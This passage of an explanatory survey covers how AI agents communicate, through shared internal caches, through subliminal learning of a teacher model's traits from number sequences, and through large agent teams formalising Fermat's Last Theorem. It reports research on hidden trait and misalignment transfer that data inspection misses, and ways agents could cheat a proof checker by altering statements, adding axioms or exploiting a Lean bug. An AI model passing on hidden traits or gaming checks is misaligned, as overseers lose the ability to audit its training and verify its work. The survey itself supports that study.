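Ramesh and Li also used different models for ordinary test questions, because two copies of the same model given the same prompt would have identical activations and no new information would pass between them. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model as sender and the 8-billion one as receiver, exchanging activations beat a written debate on 48 of 57 subjects in a broad knowledge test, while using less than a quarter of the computing power. Debate did better on school mathematics, by 75% to 64%. That makes some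 sense, since writing out the steps of a calculation helps in a way that one list of numbers probably can't.

Successors in 2026 have tried to make the exchange simpler or more flexible. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the two models' caches in a fixed proportion, without a trained fuser. The blend sometimes did better than either model alone. But the method requires caches with the same dimensions, and its experiments only paired Qwen3 models, which also split text into the same tokens. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) still uses a learned translation between different models, though copies of one model can share their caches directly. The receiver has its own input and can take in caches from several senders. This is closer to teamwork than giving both models the same question, because each agent may have information that the others lack.

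### When nobody writes the steps down

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that runs several agents, such as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, on the same model. Normally a model chooses a token after each step and reads it back in before the next one. An agent in LatentMAS instead feeds the numbers from its last layer back in directly, after a small correction that makes them resemble ordinary input. After perhaps 40 to 80 of these *latent steps*, it passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes an answer.

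This part of the cache doesn't correspond to any text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) distinguishes cache entries for ordinary input, which each belong to a token in the vocabulary, from entries for latent steps, which exist only as lists of numbers. Another copy could repeat the latent steps from the same prompt, since they involve no randomness, but receiving the cache saves it that work, just as being shown a proof saves a mathematician the trouble of finding it.

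Zou and colleagues calculate that a latent step could hold as much as 236 to 471 tokens of text, depending on the size of the model. They also prove that an agent produces the same output whether it receives the previous agent's cache or reprocesses what that agent produced. So if LatentMAS gives better answers than a team that communicates in text, the improvement must come from the latent steps, not from handing over the cache.

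Over nine benchmarks, LatentMAS improved on a single model's accuracy by 14.6% with the agents in a chain, and by 13.3% with specialists that report to a summariser. Teams whose agents wrote to each other got most of this improvement too, and LatentMAS beat them by only 2.8% and 4.6%, respectively. On one set of competition problems, the rise from 53.3% to 56.7% was one extra problem out of 30. The savings in time and tokens are much clearer, with LatentMAS finishing about four times as fast as the teams that wrote and using 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

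If a latent step conveyed hundreds of tokens' worth of useful thought, the difference in accuracy would probably be bigger. Perhaps text already conveyed what mattered in these tasks, or perhaps the models, which weren't trained to think this way, can't make much use of the extra capacity.

So far, passing internal states mostly gives copies of one model a capacity advantage, letting the team reach a similar answer sooner. People have no equivalent, but a human team that shares its source documents loses less from this than the size of the models' caches suggests.

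### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the *teacher*, to love owls.
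2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a *student*, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

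The student often names the owl, and may bring up owls when answering everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues got the same result with other animals, and with teachers that acquired a trait through training instead of an instruction. Misaligned behaviour can also pass to the student, although Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, describe that effect as modest and diffuse, with the student getting somewhat worse in general rather than acquiring a specific bad habit.

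Subliminal learning is a very inefficient way to communicate. A typical experiment uses 10,000 sequences of up to ten numbers, and each three-digit number carries up to 10 bits. The data therefore uses up to about a million bits to convey a preference that could be stated in three words, "You love owls". Subliminal learning matters because it can happen without anyone intending it, and because a person who checks the training data sees only numbers.

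Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, compare subliminal learning to the way children become more willing to try unfamiliar food after watching adults eat it. The comparison is limited because the child can see the food. In their experiment, a teacher model had learned to prefer pictures of one animal. It then counted coloured shapes in unrelated pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these numbers chose the teacher's animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher.

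### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that predicts the effect when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from. Fine-tuning has moved the teacher a short distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, for example towards liking owls:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$$

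Now give both models inputs that have nothing to do with owls. Their outputs differ slightly, by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight goes up a little. Suppose the student takes one small step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This step is

$$\delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\Delta$$

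Multiplying the step by $\Delta$ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

$$\delta\theta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Because a square can't be negative, the student never steps away from the teacher, and it steps towards the teacher whenever the teacher's fine-tuning has any effect on the outputs, whatever the inputs are about. Hatami and colleagues link this to behaviour. The direction $\Delta$ made the teacher like owls, so the part of the student's step along $\Delta$ also pushes the student towards liking owls. The rest of the step may push the other way, which is one reason the preference doesn't always appear.

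The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. Two unrelated models differ by more than a small step, and the same weight has a different function in each, which is also why averaging unrelated models fails.

Even for related models, the theorem covers only one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas a student in the experiments takes hundreds of steps and trains only on numbers sampled from the teacher. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment above, where the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instruction. For that case, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves separately that, with unlimited, unfiltered data, no other instruction would predict the teacher's numbers as well as the one that produced them. The numbers therefore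 identify the instruction in principle, but this doesn't guarantee that a student will act on it.

### An effect that comes and goes

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but much less consistently in models with public weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Even in Qwen, the effect was fragile. Qwen normally runs with a standing instruction saying that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. After training under this instruction on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. When Nief and colleagues removed the instruction and asked again, the figure was 13%. The new preference apparently depended on the word "Qwen".

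The training method also mattered. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a correction to them. The *rank* limits how many independent directions the correction can take. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA.

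Feng and colleagues have since shown that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at the same learning rate, which was much too low for the smallest ranks. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the students with the lowest ranks picked up the preference best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, students with all their weights trained also picked up the preference strongly.

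New sequences strengthened the preference far more than repeating old ones. Higher-rank students that went through 10,000 sequences 40 times still had a weaker preference than those that went through 25,800 sequences twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorise the numbers. When memorising would take too much capacity, the student has to find a simpler rule that fits, and a preference for cats seems to be part of such a rule. This is a little alarming, because limiting how far a model can change is a common way to prevent side effects of training, and here it made the side effect stronger.

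Morgulis and Hewitt produced the effect in models that had seemed immune. They added a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the teacher's internal state while it wrote, instead of giving it instructions. Steered teachers passed on animal preferences in all four models tested, while instructed teachers did so in only one. Steered teachers also made their students more likely to produce whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", though the probability remained low. The students' internal states shifted in the direction of the steering vector, mostly in the same layers where Morgulis and Hewitt had added it to the teacher.

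### How a number can carry an owl

There are several explanations, which may describe different parts of the same process. Zur and colleagues think that tokens are entangled. A model has far more tokens to choose from than dimensions to represent them in, so whatever makes "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens more likely, such as "087". A student that learns to write "087" more often then becomes a little more likely to say "owl". Schrodi and colleagues point to the few places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they left those places out of training, the effect disappeared. According to Blank and colleagues, the student effectively learns a steering vector that acts like the teacher's instruction.

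Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for traits to transfer. This is mostly right, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Preferences transfer between them more easily when the teacher writes ordinary answers to ordinary questions, even after filters have removed every answer that mentions the subject. Later work found that people and AI judges could often still tell from the remaining answers what the teacher liked. The student may also be inferring the preference from these answers, in which case the transfer is not very subliminal.

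The preference in the numbers can also be recovered. Hu and colleagues wrote SALVE, a program that searches for the instruction that best explains a dataset. It first finds a list of numbers that works like an instruction, then has the model put it into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the right animal. One result for the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

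SALVE also worked on datasets from Llama models, although students trained on them in the usual way showed hardly any change. The preference was in the data, and they picked it up once Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens or emojis to the students' standing instruction, apparently because this gave the students somewhere to store what they had learned.

### What agents use in 2026

Agents in everyday use still write to each other. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (August 2026) states that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language. One sentence in a paper isn't conclusive, since companies seldom describe how their products work internally, but the claim is consistent with the practical obstacles to passing internal states.

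*Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 methods for passing internal states, but most of the experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading ones. Ramesh and Li also note that their method needs access to a model's internals, which customers who use a model over the internet don't have. A model's developer could pass caches between its own agents. It would mainly gain speed, but it would lose messages that its staff can read and that work with any other company's model.

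Subliminal learning doesn't require such a decision. Feng and colleagues note that models now write training data for other models, filter it and grade the results. A developer that trains a new model on the output of a close relative has already met the main condition for subliminal learning. Hu and colleagues cite early evidence of similar effects in data that nobody had designed to produce them. It is not yet clear how strong these effects are in the leading models. Inspecting the data won't be enough to find out, because Feng and colleagues found that the same sequences could leave one student model almost unchanged and give another a strong preference, depending on how they trained it.

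## A thousand agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Text is a slow way for agents to communicate compared with weights or internal states, but in 2026 it was enough for two teams of agents to finish a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, so the agents weren't looking for a new result. They had to *formalise* the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first complete formalisation in September 2026. In November it announced that a much larger team had done the job again in little more than a day.

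### What the computer checks

Wiles first presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took him about a year to close. The published version is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work. Written out in full, the proof runs to several thousand pages, as Kevin Buzzard explains in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, slides for an April 2026 talk. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads the main human effort to formalise the proof.

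Both Buzzard's group and the agents use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Theorems and proofs in Lean are pieces of code. A core program, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. One way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is:

```
theorem fermat_last_theorem (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
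    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

To trust the result, a mathematician has to read this statement but not the millions of lines of proof behind it. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how many mistakes the agents made while writing it. They could still have cheated by changing the statement, adding an axiom that assumes what they had to prove, or leaving in a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

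Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company ruled these out for the first proof. People wrote the one-line goal, and a separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement. The final build fails if it contains a `sorry` or any axiom beyond the three that Lean's main library, Mathlib, relies on.

That leaves bugs in Lean itself, which do occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that makes a tiny bogus proof of the theorem look checked. A second checker with independently written code is unlikely to have the same bug. Anthropic ran one called nanoda, a reimplementation of Lean's kernel in another programming language, and it accepted the whole proof.

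Lean also makes teamwork easier. Because it checks proofs automatically, an agent can build on another agent's theorem without reading the proof or assessing the agent that wrote it. Most work has no such check, so a team that does well at formalisation could do much worse at, say, writing a policy report.

### Why the first attempts failed

The first run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. A small team at Anthropic started it, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem. People wrote no mathematics. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much code as Mathlib contains.

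Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab where Peng's group built the Prove2Me platform. About 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, came from these attempts. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to the platform.

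Prove2Me keeps a graph of mathematical statements. To see how it works, suppose Fermat's equation had a solution with a prime exponent $p$ of at least 5. Mathematicians can use the solution to write down an equation called the Frey curve:

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p)$$

Wiles's argument shows that this curve must be *modular*, which means it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Ken Ribet then imply that there must be a modular form of one specific type. No form of that type exists, so there can't be a solution.

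Fermat's Last Theorem is at the top of the graph and links to these results below it. An agent can prove that the theorem follows from them before anyone has proved any of them. Other agents keep splitting each result into smaller statements until the pieces are easy enough to prove from Mathlib.

Each statement had its own *card*, with a description in ordinary language that made it easier to find and reuse. Any agent could split a card or query the graph for unproved cards that were ready to work on. Lean checked each proof against only the statements directly below it, so no agent had to wait for those statements to be proved or edit the same file as another agent. Once an agent had proved the last open card under a statement, the platform marked that statement as proved and updated the statements above it. At 10 pm on 17 August, an agent proved the last open card in the graph, and within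 seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

So an agent didn't have to remember the whole project or follow what dozens of others were writing. The agents in the failed attempts could presumably write to each other just as fast, but they lacked a reliable shared record of what was done and what was left. Anthropic changed other parts of the software at the same time, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that fast communication is of little use to a team that can't keep track of its work.

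### What the agents told each other

Lean can check a proof, but it can't determine whether an unproved statement is true. If the statement on a card is false as written, agents may spend hours trying to prove it, and everything that depends on it has to wait. So other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it.

On the last morning, a reviewer approved a false lemma. Before anyone had started on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms. Two days earlier, an agent had found a false statement at 10:10 am, and by 12:54 pm the team had corrected it and proved the entire branch that depended on it. The agents also corrected each other's plans. One had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, and another pointed out that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the team expected to take months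 to prove.

The agents were copies of the same model, and Genewein and colleagues considered it an open question how much copies can benefit from differences between them. In these cases, a second copy noticed what the first had missed, perhaps only because it came to the problem while working on a different task. However, Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, so they are poor evidence of how often a reviewer caught an error and how often they all missed one.

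The agents were less good at estimating how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. They had estimated "weeks" for another step, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent working on it had already written the hard part for something else.

They also shared less than they could have. Prove2Me stopped agents from duplicating the large pieces of the project, but not the small ones. The graph contained the main statements, while each agent wrote supporting lemmas in its own proof file. According to an assessment Claude wrote after the run, about two in five of the theorem statements in these files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

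### A lead, 999 helpers and a database

The November run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) tested whether agents could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The team had 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, with only general-purpose tools.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead's instructions were to split the problem into parts and assign them. The helpers' instructions were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The software also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time. Otherwise the agents had to organise themselves.

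The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so the lead probably didn't need to talk to each of the other 999 agents separately. Martin and colleagues chose an ordinary SQL database, the kind many business applications use, partly because Claude could already use one and partly because it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once.

Claiming a task is a good example of why that matters. Suppose two helpers both see that task 37 is free. If each simply wrote its name next to the task, the second would overwrite the first, and both might spend an hour on the same lemma. A database can prevent this with a command along these lines:

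```
UPDATE tasks SET owner = 'helper_412'
WHERE id = 37 AND owner IS NULL;
```

The command assigns the task only if it still has no owner. When two such commands arrive together, the database makes one wait for the other. The first changes the row, and the second then changes nothing because the task has an owner. The helper that sent the second command knows to pick another task without consulting the other helper.

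The agents kept their proofs in Git, which programmers use to combine changes from many people. Each agent worked on its own *branch*, a separate version of the files, and asked to merge its finished proofs into the main branch, where a grader checked them. Other agents could then build on them.

Martin and colleagues had run a whole team on one machine, but that stopped working at about 100 agents. More than half of their 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Checking Lean code takes a lot of computing. Building the August proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Martin and colleagues solved the problem by giving each agent its own small virtual machine. These machines had no internet access, and software on them checked every command and file edit before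 it took effect. The limit of about 100 agents therefore came from the hardware and isn't evidence of how many agents can coordinate.

### Where the speed came from

The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the August team.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
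| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human instructions | Database, Git and a lead agent |
| Provided at the start | The goal, Mathlib and existing human-written code | 60 statements, their definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |

The time a team needs is the number of tokens it has to write divided by the number it writes per hour. The August team wrote about 23 million tokens an hour and the November team about 70 million. The November team therefore wrote about three times as fast, and it needed roughly a third as many tokens, which together account for the ninefold gain.

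Writing faster is a capacity advantage, but a smaller one than the team's size suggests. The November team had at least ten times as many agents but produced only three times as many tokens per hour. Some helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for results from others.

It is harder to say why the November team had to write so much less, but one likely reason is that Martin and colleagues gave it a large head start. The 60 statements were the final theorem and 59 milestones, so the agents didn't have to work out the main structure of the proof. They also received the definitions used in those statements. The August team had to build much of this itself, because Mathlib lacked many of the objects that Wiles's proof is about. The 47 lemmas also came with finished proofs from the August run.

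The model was also newer and probably better at mathematics. Sharing code through a common branch may have helped shorten the proof too, but it can't be the main reason. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the August proof files were copied from elsewhere in the proof. Without those copies and the generated boilerplate, the August proof would still be about four times as long as the November one.

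The project had no control group of agents working without communication. With the same total budget, a thousand isolated agents would each have had 2 million tokens for a job that took the team 2 billion. They would almost certainly have failed, but that would only confirm that the work has to be divided. A more informative test would be to let the agents share finished proofs but take away their notes, or to vary the size of the team while keeping the model and the starting material the same.

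Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment. It shows that 1,000 agents can work on one connected problem for a day without the confusion that ended the early attempts, though they had a map of the proof from an earlier team and might not have managed without it. Not every large theorem needs so many agents. Anthropic mentions a small experiment in which agents on three personal subscriptions, working together through Prove2Me, took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

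### Compared with Buzzard's project

The five years of Buzzard's project are the length of his grant, not the time people need for the same job, so comparing them with 11 days, or 28.7 hours, would be misleading. In June 2025, eight months into the project, Buzzard (2025) described it as teaching a modern proof of the theorem to Lean. According to Claude's assessment, the funding runs from October 2024 to September 2029, and the goal for that period is to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, not to complete the proof. The group plans to assume those results for now.

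The two projects also produce different things. Buzzard's group is writing a library for other mathematicians. People review every change, and the general parts move into Mathlib. The August proof establishes many of the famous results it relies on only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Claude judged that it is unreadable as mathematics and would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical rules for new code. It is also hard to maintain, since moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually.

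The agents built on Mathlib, which people had written over many years, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalisation of a special case.

A finished human project gives a better idea of the difference in pace. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers took about 18 months to formalise a difficult modern theorem by Peter Scholze. It was a different theorem, and the volunteers presumably had other things to do, so the exact ratio of 18 months to 11 days means little. But no human group has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in full, and I don't think the choice of comparison alone can explain a difference this large.

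The cost doesn't explain it either. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that price, the text the November team wrote would cost about $80,000, and everything the agents read would cost extra.

Buzzard compiled the August proof himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, which is fair, as everyone already believed the theorem. He was more enthusiastic about the method, telling Anthropic that automatic formalisation could find errors in published mathematics and reduce the work of referees, and that the agents' proof was robust enough for others to build on. People will probably be slow to do so. By Claude's account, Mathlib already has more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, and its rules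 require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them.

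## When communicating agents beat the same number working alone

The large Fermat run that Martin and colleagues describe had no control group, so it can't show how much the agents gained by communicating. In other experiments, researchers give the same task to a team of $k$ agents that share what they find and to a control group of $k$ agents that work alone, with the same budget for each agent. They compare the team's result with the best result from the control group.

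The independent agents are harder to beat than one might expect, because every extra attempt is another chance to succeed. If one agent solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent agents solves it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. A team of five communicating agents that succeeds 41% of the time therefore does about four times as well as a single agent, but no better than five agents working alone.

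### Debate

Early research on communication between models mostly used *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds. Some early papers reported better answers, but *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work in which debate often did no better than a single model reasoning step by step, although it used much more computing power. Agents gave in to a mistaken majority, or settled on a compromise between an expert's answer and a non-expert's.

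In a typical debate, every agent sees the same question and none can check an answer, so their messages contain opinions but no new evidence. But agents that work for hours and run code can discover things and tell each other, so the debate results are a poor guide to what these agents can gain from communicating.

### A shared directory

Park and colleagues, from UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research, kept communication as simple as possible. They started several copies of the same model on one task, without a leader or assigned roles. Each agent had its own context and a directory for its drafts. The agents shared a log that they could add to but not edit, along with records of what had worked, what had failed and how each approach had scored.

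Before starting, each agent claimed a numbered slot by creating a directory. Like the task database in the Fermat run, this kept two agents from taking the same slot. The agent then had to announce an approach that differed from those already claimed. Under its instructions, it was also to switch to another agent's approach only if the results were clearly better, and to keep at least one variation of its own.

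The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the games as easy and even fun for people. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily too. To leave room for improvement, Park and colleagues chose an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finishes fewer than 1% of games alone. The table shows how often at least one agent finished a game, averaged over 25 games.

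| Number of agents | Working alone | Working as a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

So a team of three was worth about four times as many independent agents, and a team of five nearly seven times as many.

These averages come from very few games. Teams of five finished only four of the 25, and two of those account for most of the gap. In one, five independent agents succeeded 40% of the time and the team succeeded every time. In the other, LP85, none of 64 single agents succeeded, but the team did 65% of the time. Judging by the single-agent results, 33 independent agents would match the team's average without ever finishing LP85, because they would finish each of the remaining two games about half the time, compared with 20% and 15% for the team. The 33-agent figure therefore combines games where the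 team had a modest advantage with one where no number of independent agents seems to be enough.

The computing budgets weren't quite equal either. Each agent could make the same number of moves in the game, but thinking and writing messages didn't count as moves, and the teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens don't explain the result, because independent agents would need 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match them. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent all the moves of a team of five in two of the games. It never finished one of them, and on LP85 it cleared no level in more than 10% of its runs.

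The benchmark's official score compares an agent's moves with those of people playing for the first time. An agent that matched the human baseline on every level would score 100%. The average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents, and the team's best member scored 13.6%. Communication helped everyone on the team, but these teams were still much worse at the games than one person.

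### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In another task, the agents had to write a program that packs Tetris-like pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. Park and colleagues ran 60 agents alone and another 60 in 20 teams of three for three hours. The best team's program filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best single agent and 89.4% for the previous record.

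According to the log, the winning team's early programs placed each piece as low as possible, which left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. One agent proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most filled squares, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score for half an hour. A second agent wrote a version from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of every piece. A third agent then counted the walls of the box as filled squares, so pieces also fitted snugly into the corners.

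The scores are for the best run on each side, so a typical team may have had a smaller lead. With up to 72 hours, teams of four reached 92.2% with one model and 91.0% with the other, again beating the best single agents. But they did worse than the three-hour team, probably because Park and colleagues ran only two long teams per model and luck strongly affects the best score.

The last task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a program of 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents had one of 3,160 bytes. The smallest human solution that Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461 bytes. They made it by compressing one programmer's small open-source model, so it isn't a very demanding standard and is a weak guide to what a human team could do in four days.

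The final program again combined several agents' ideas. One agent found a design that reuses the same layer nine times, and the others adopted it within ten minutes. Later, the same agent was working on a 1,993-byte version when the team already had one of 1,970 bytes. It combined its version with another agent's scoring layer, which it couldn't have done working alone, and got down to 1,959 bytes.

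### Why long tasks favour a team

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs two improvements, one after the other. Agent A would take one hour to find the first and five to find the second, while agent B would take four hours for the first and two for the second. Working alone, each needs six hours. If A shares the first improvement as soon as it finds it, B can find the second two hours later, so the team finishes in three hours.

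In general, let $X_{ij}$ be the time agent $i$ needs for step $j$ of a task with $m$ steps. Then

$$T_{\text{alone}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i X_{ij}$$

Independent agents finish quickly only if one of them is quick at every step, whereas in a team that shares its results, a different agent can be the quick one each time. If a task has ten steps, and each takes an agent an hour on average with no way to predict when the breakthrough will come, a team of five will almost certainly finish within five hours. The chance that at least one of five independent agents will finish in that time is 15%.

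This best case assumes that sharing takes no time, that the agents can tell whether a step was an improvement, and that they keep searching in different places after they share. If all five agents pursue the same idea, they are no faster than one. If the task has only one step, the two formulas give the same time, so communicating doesn't help.

Agents may get much of the benefit without talking to each other. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) observed that separate runs of one agent often get stuck at very different scores, apparently because each stays close to its early ideas. His method runs several copies for a fixed time, keeps the best one's work, and restarts all the copies from there with an empty conversation. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this scored 44% better than taking the best of several independent runs with the same total computing power. The copies never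 exchange messages. The gain looks more like a capacity advantage than social skill, since it depends on effortlessly copying one agent's files to a fresh agent.

### When independent agents do better

Communicating teams start slowly. In the games, independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and in the digit task they led for about the first hour. When a team of five had to share one agent's budget of moves, it did worse than a single agent with that budget, because no agent on the team could explore far enough to find anything worth sharing.

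Park and colleagues also tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks where the official check runs only after the agents have finished. A single agent completed 52.5% of the tasks and a team of two completed 60.7%. When two agents worked independently, at least one of them succeeded on 62.4%. The last two figures differ by only one or two tasks, and the higher one relies on the official check to pick the better of two results. A user without such a check would have to guess which agent was right, and might prefer the team's single answer.

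Agents can sometimes learn to work together even on questions like those in the debate experiments. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that learned how to organise discussions from a few dozen practice problems. They averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while their strongest member scored 58.7% with the same computing power. Counting every problem that at least one member solved alone would give only 59.0%, so the teams solved problems that none of their members had solved independently. Teams gained more when their members were better at recognising correct reasoning, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks.

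### 266 flaws against 21

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a much larger effect. The company asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and gave them a forum for coordinating. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21.

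But the team used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were also outside the projects' core directories, where the independent agents had been told to focus. The table adjusts for one difference at a time.

| | Team | Independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
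| Flaws in core directories per million tokens | About 5 | 3.2 | About 1.5 |

Anthropic calls the two methods comparable within the core directories. The remaining difference could be chance, since one side of the comparison has only 21 flaws. But the last row also counts the tokens the team spent outside those directories, so the team may have been more efficient than it appears.

Much of the headline ratio therefore comes from the team's larger budget and its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find, both of which independent agents could also have had. A better control would give 45 isolated agents the team's instructions and all 27 million tokens. Those agents would probably duplicate many of each other's findings, which a forum helps to avoid, so the team might still do considerably better. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw,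 and Anthropic expects this to outperform uncoordinated searching in future.

Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the team missed nine of the 21 despite its much larger budget. For someone trying to secure the software, it makes sense to use both methods.

### How much of the work can be divided

In all these experiments the agents were looking for something. Other jobs consist of known work, and the question is how much of it can go on at the same time. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, sets the limit. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be split among $n$ workers and the rest has to be done in order, they can be faster than one worker by at most

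$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

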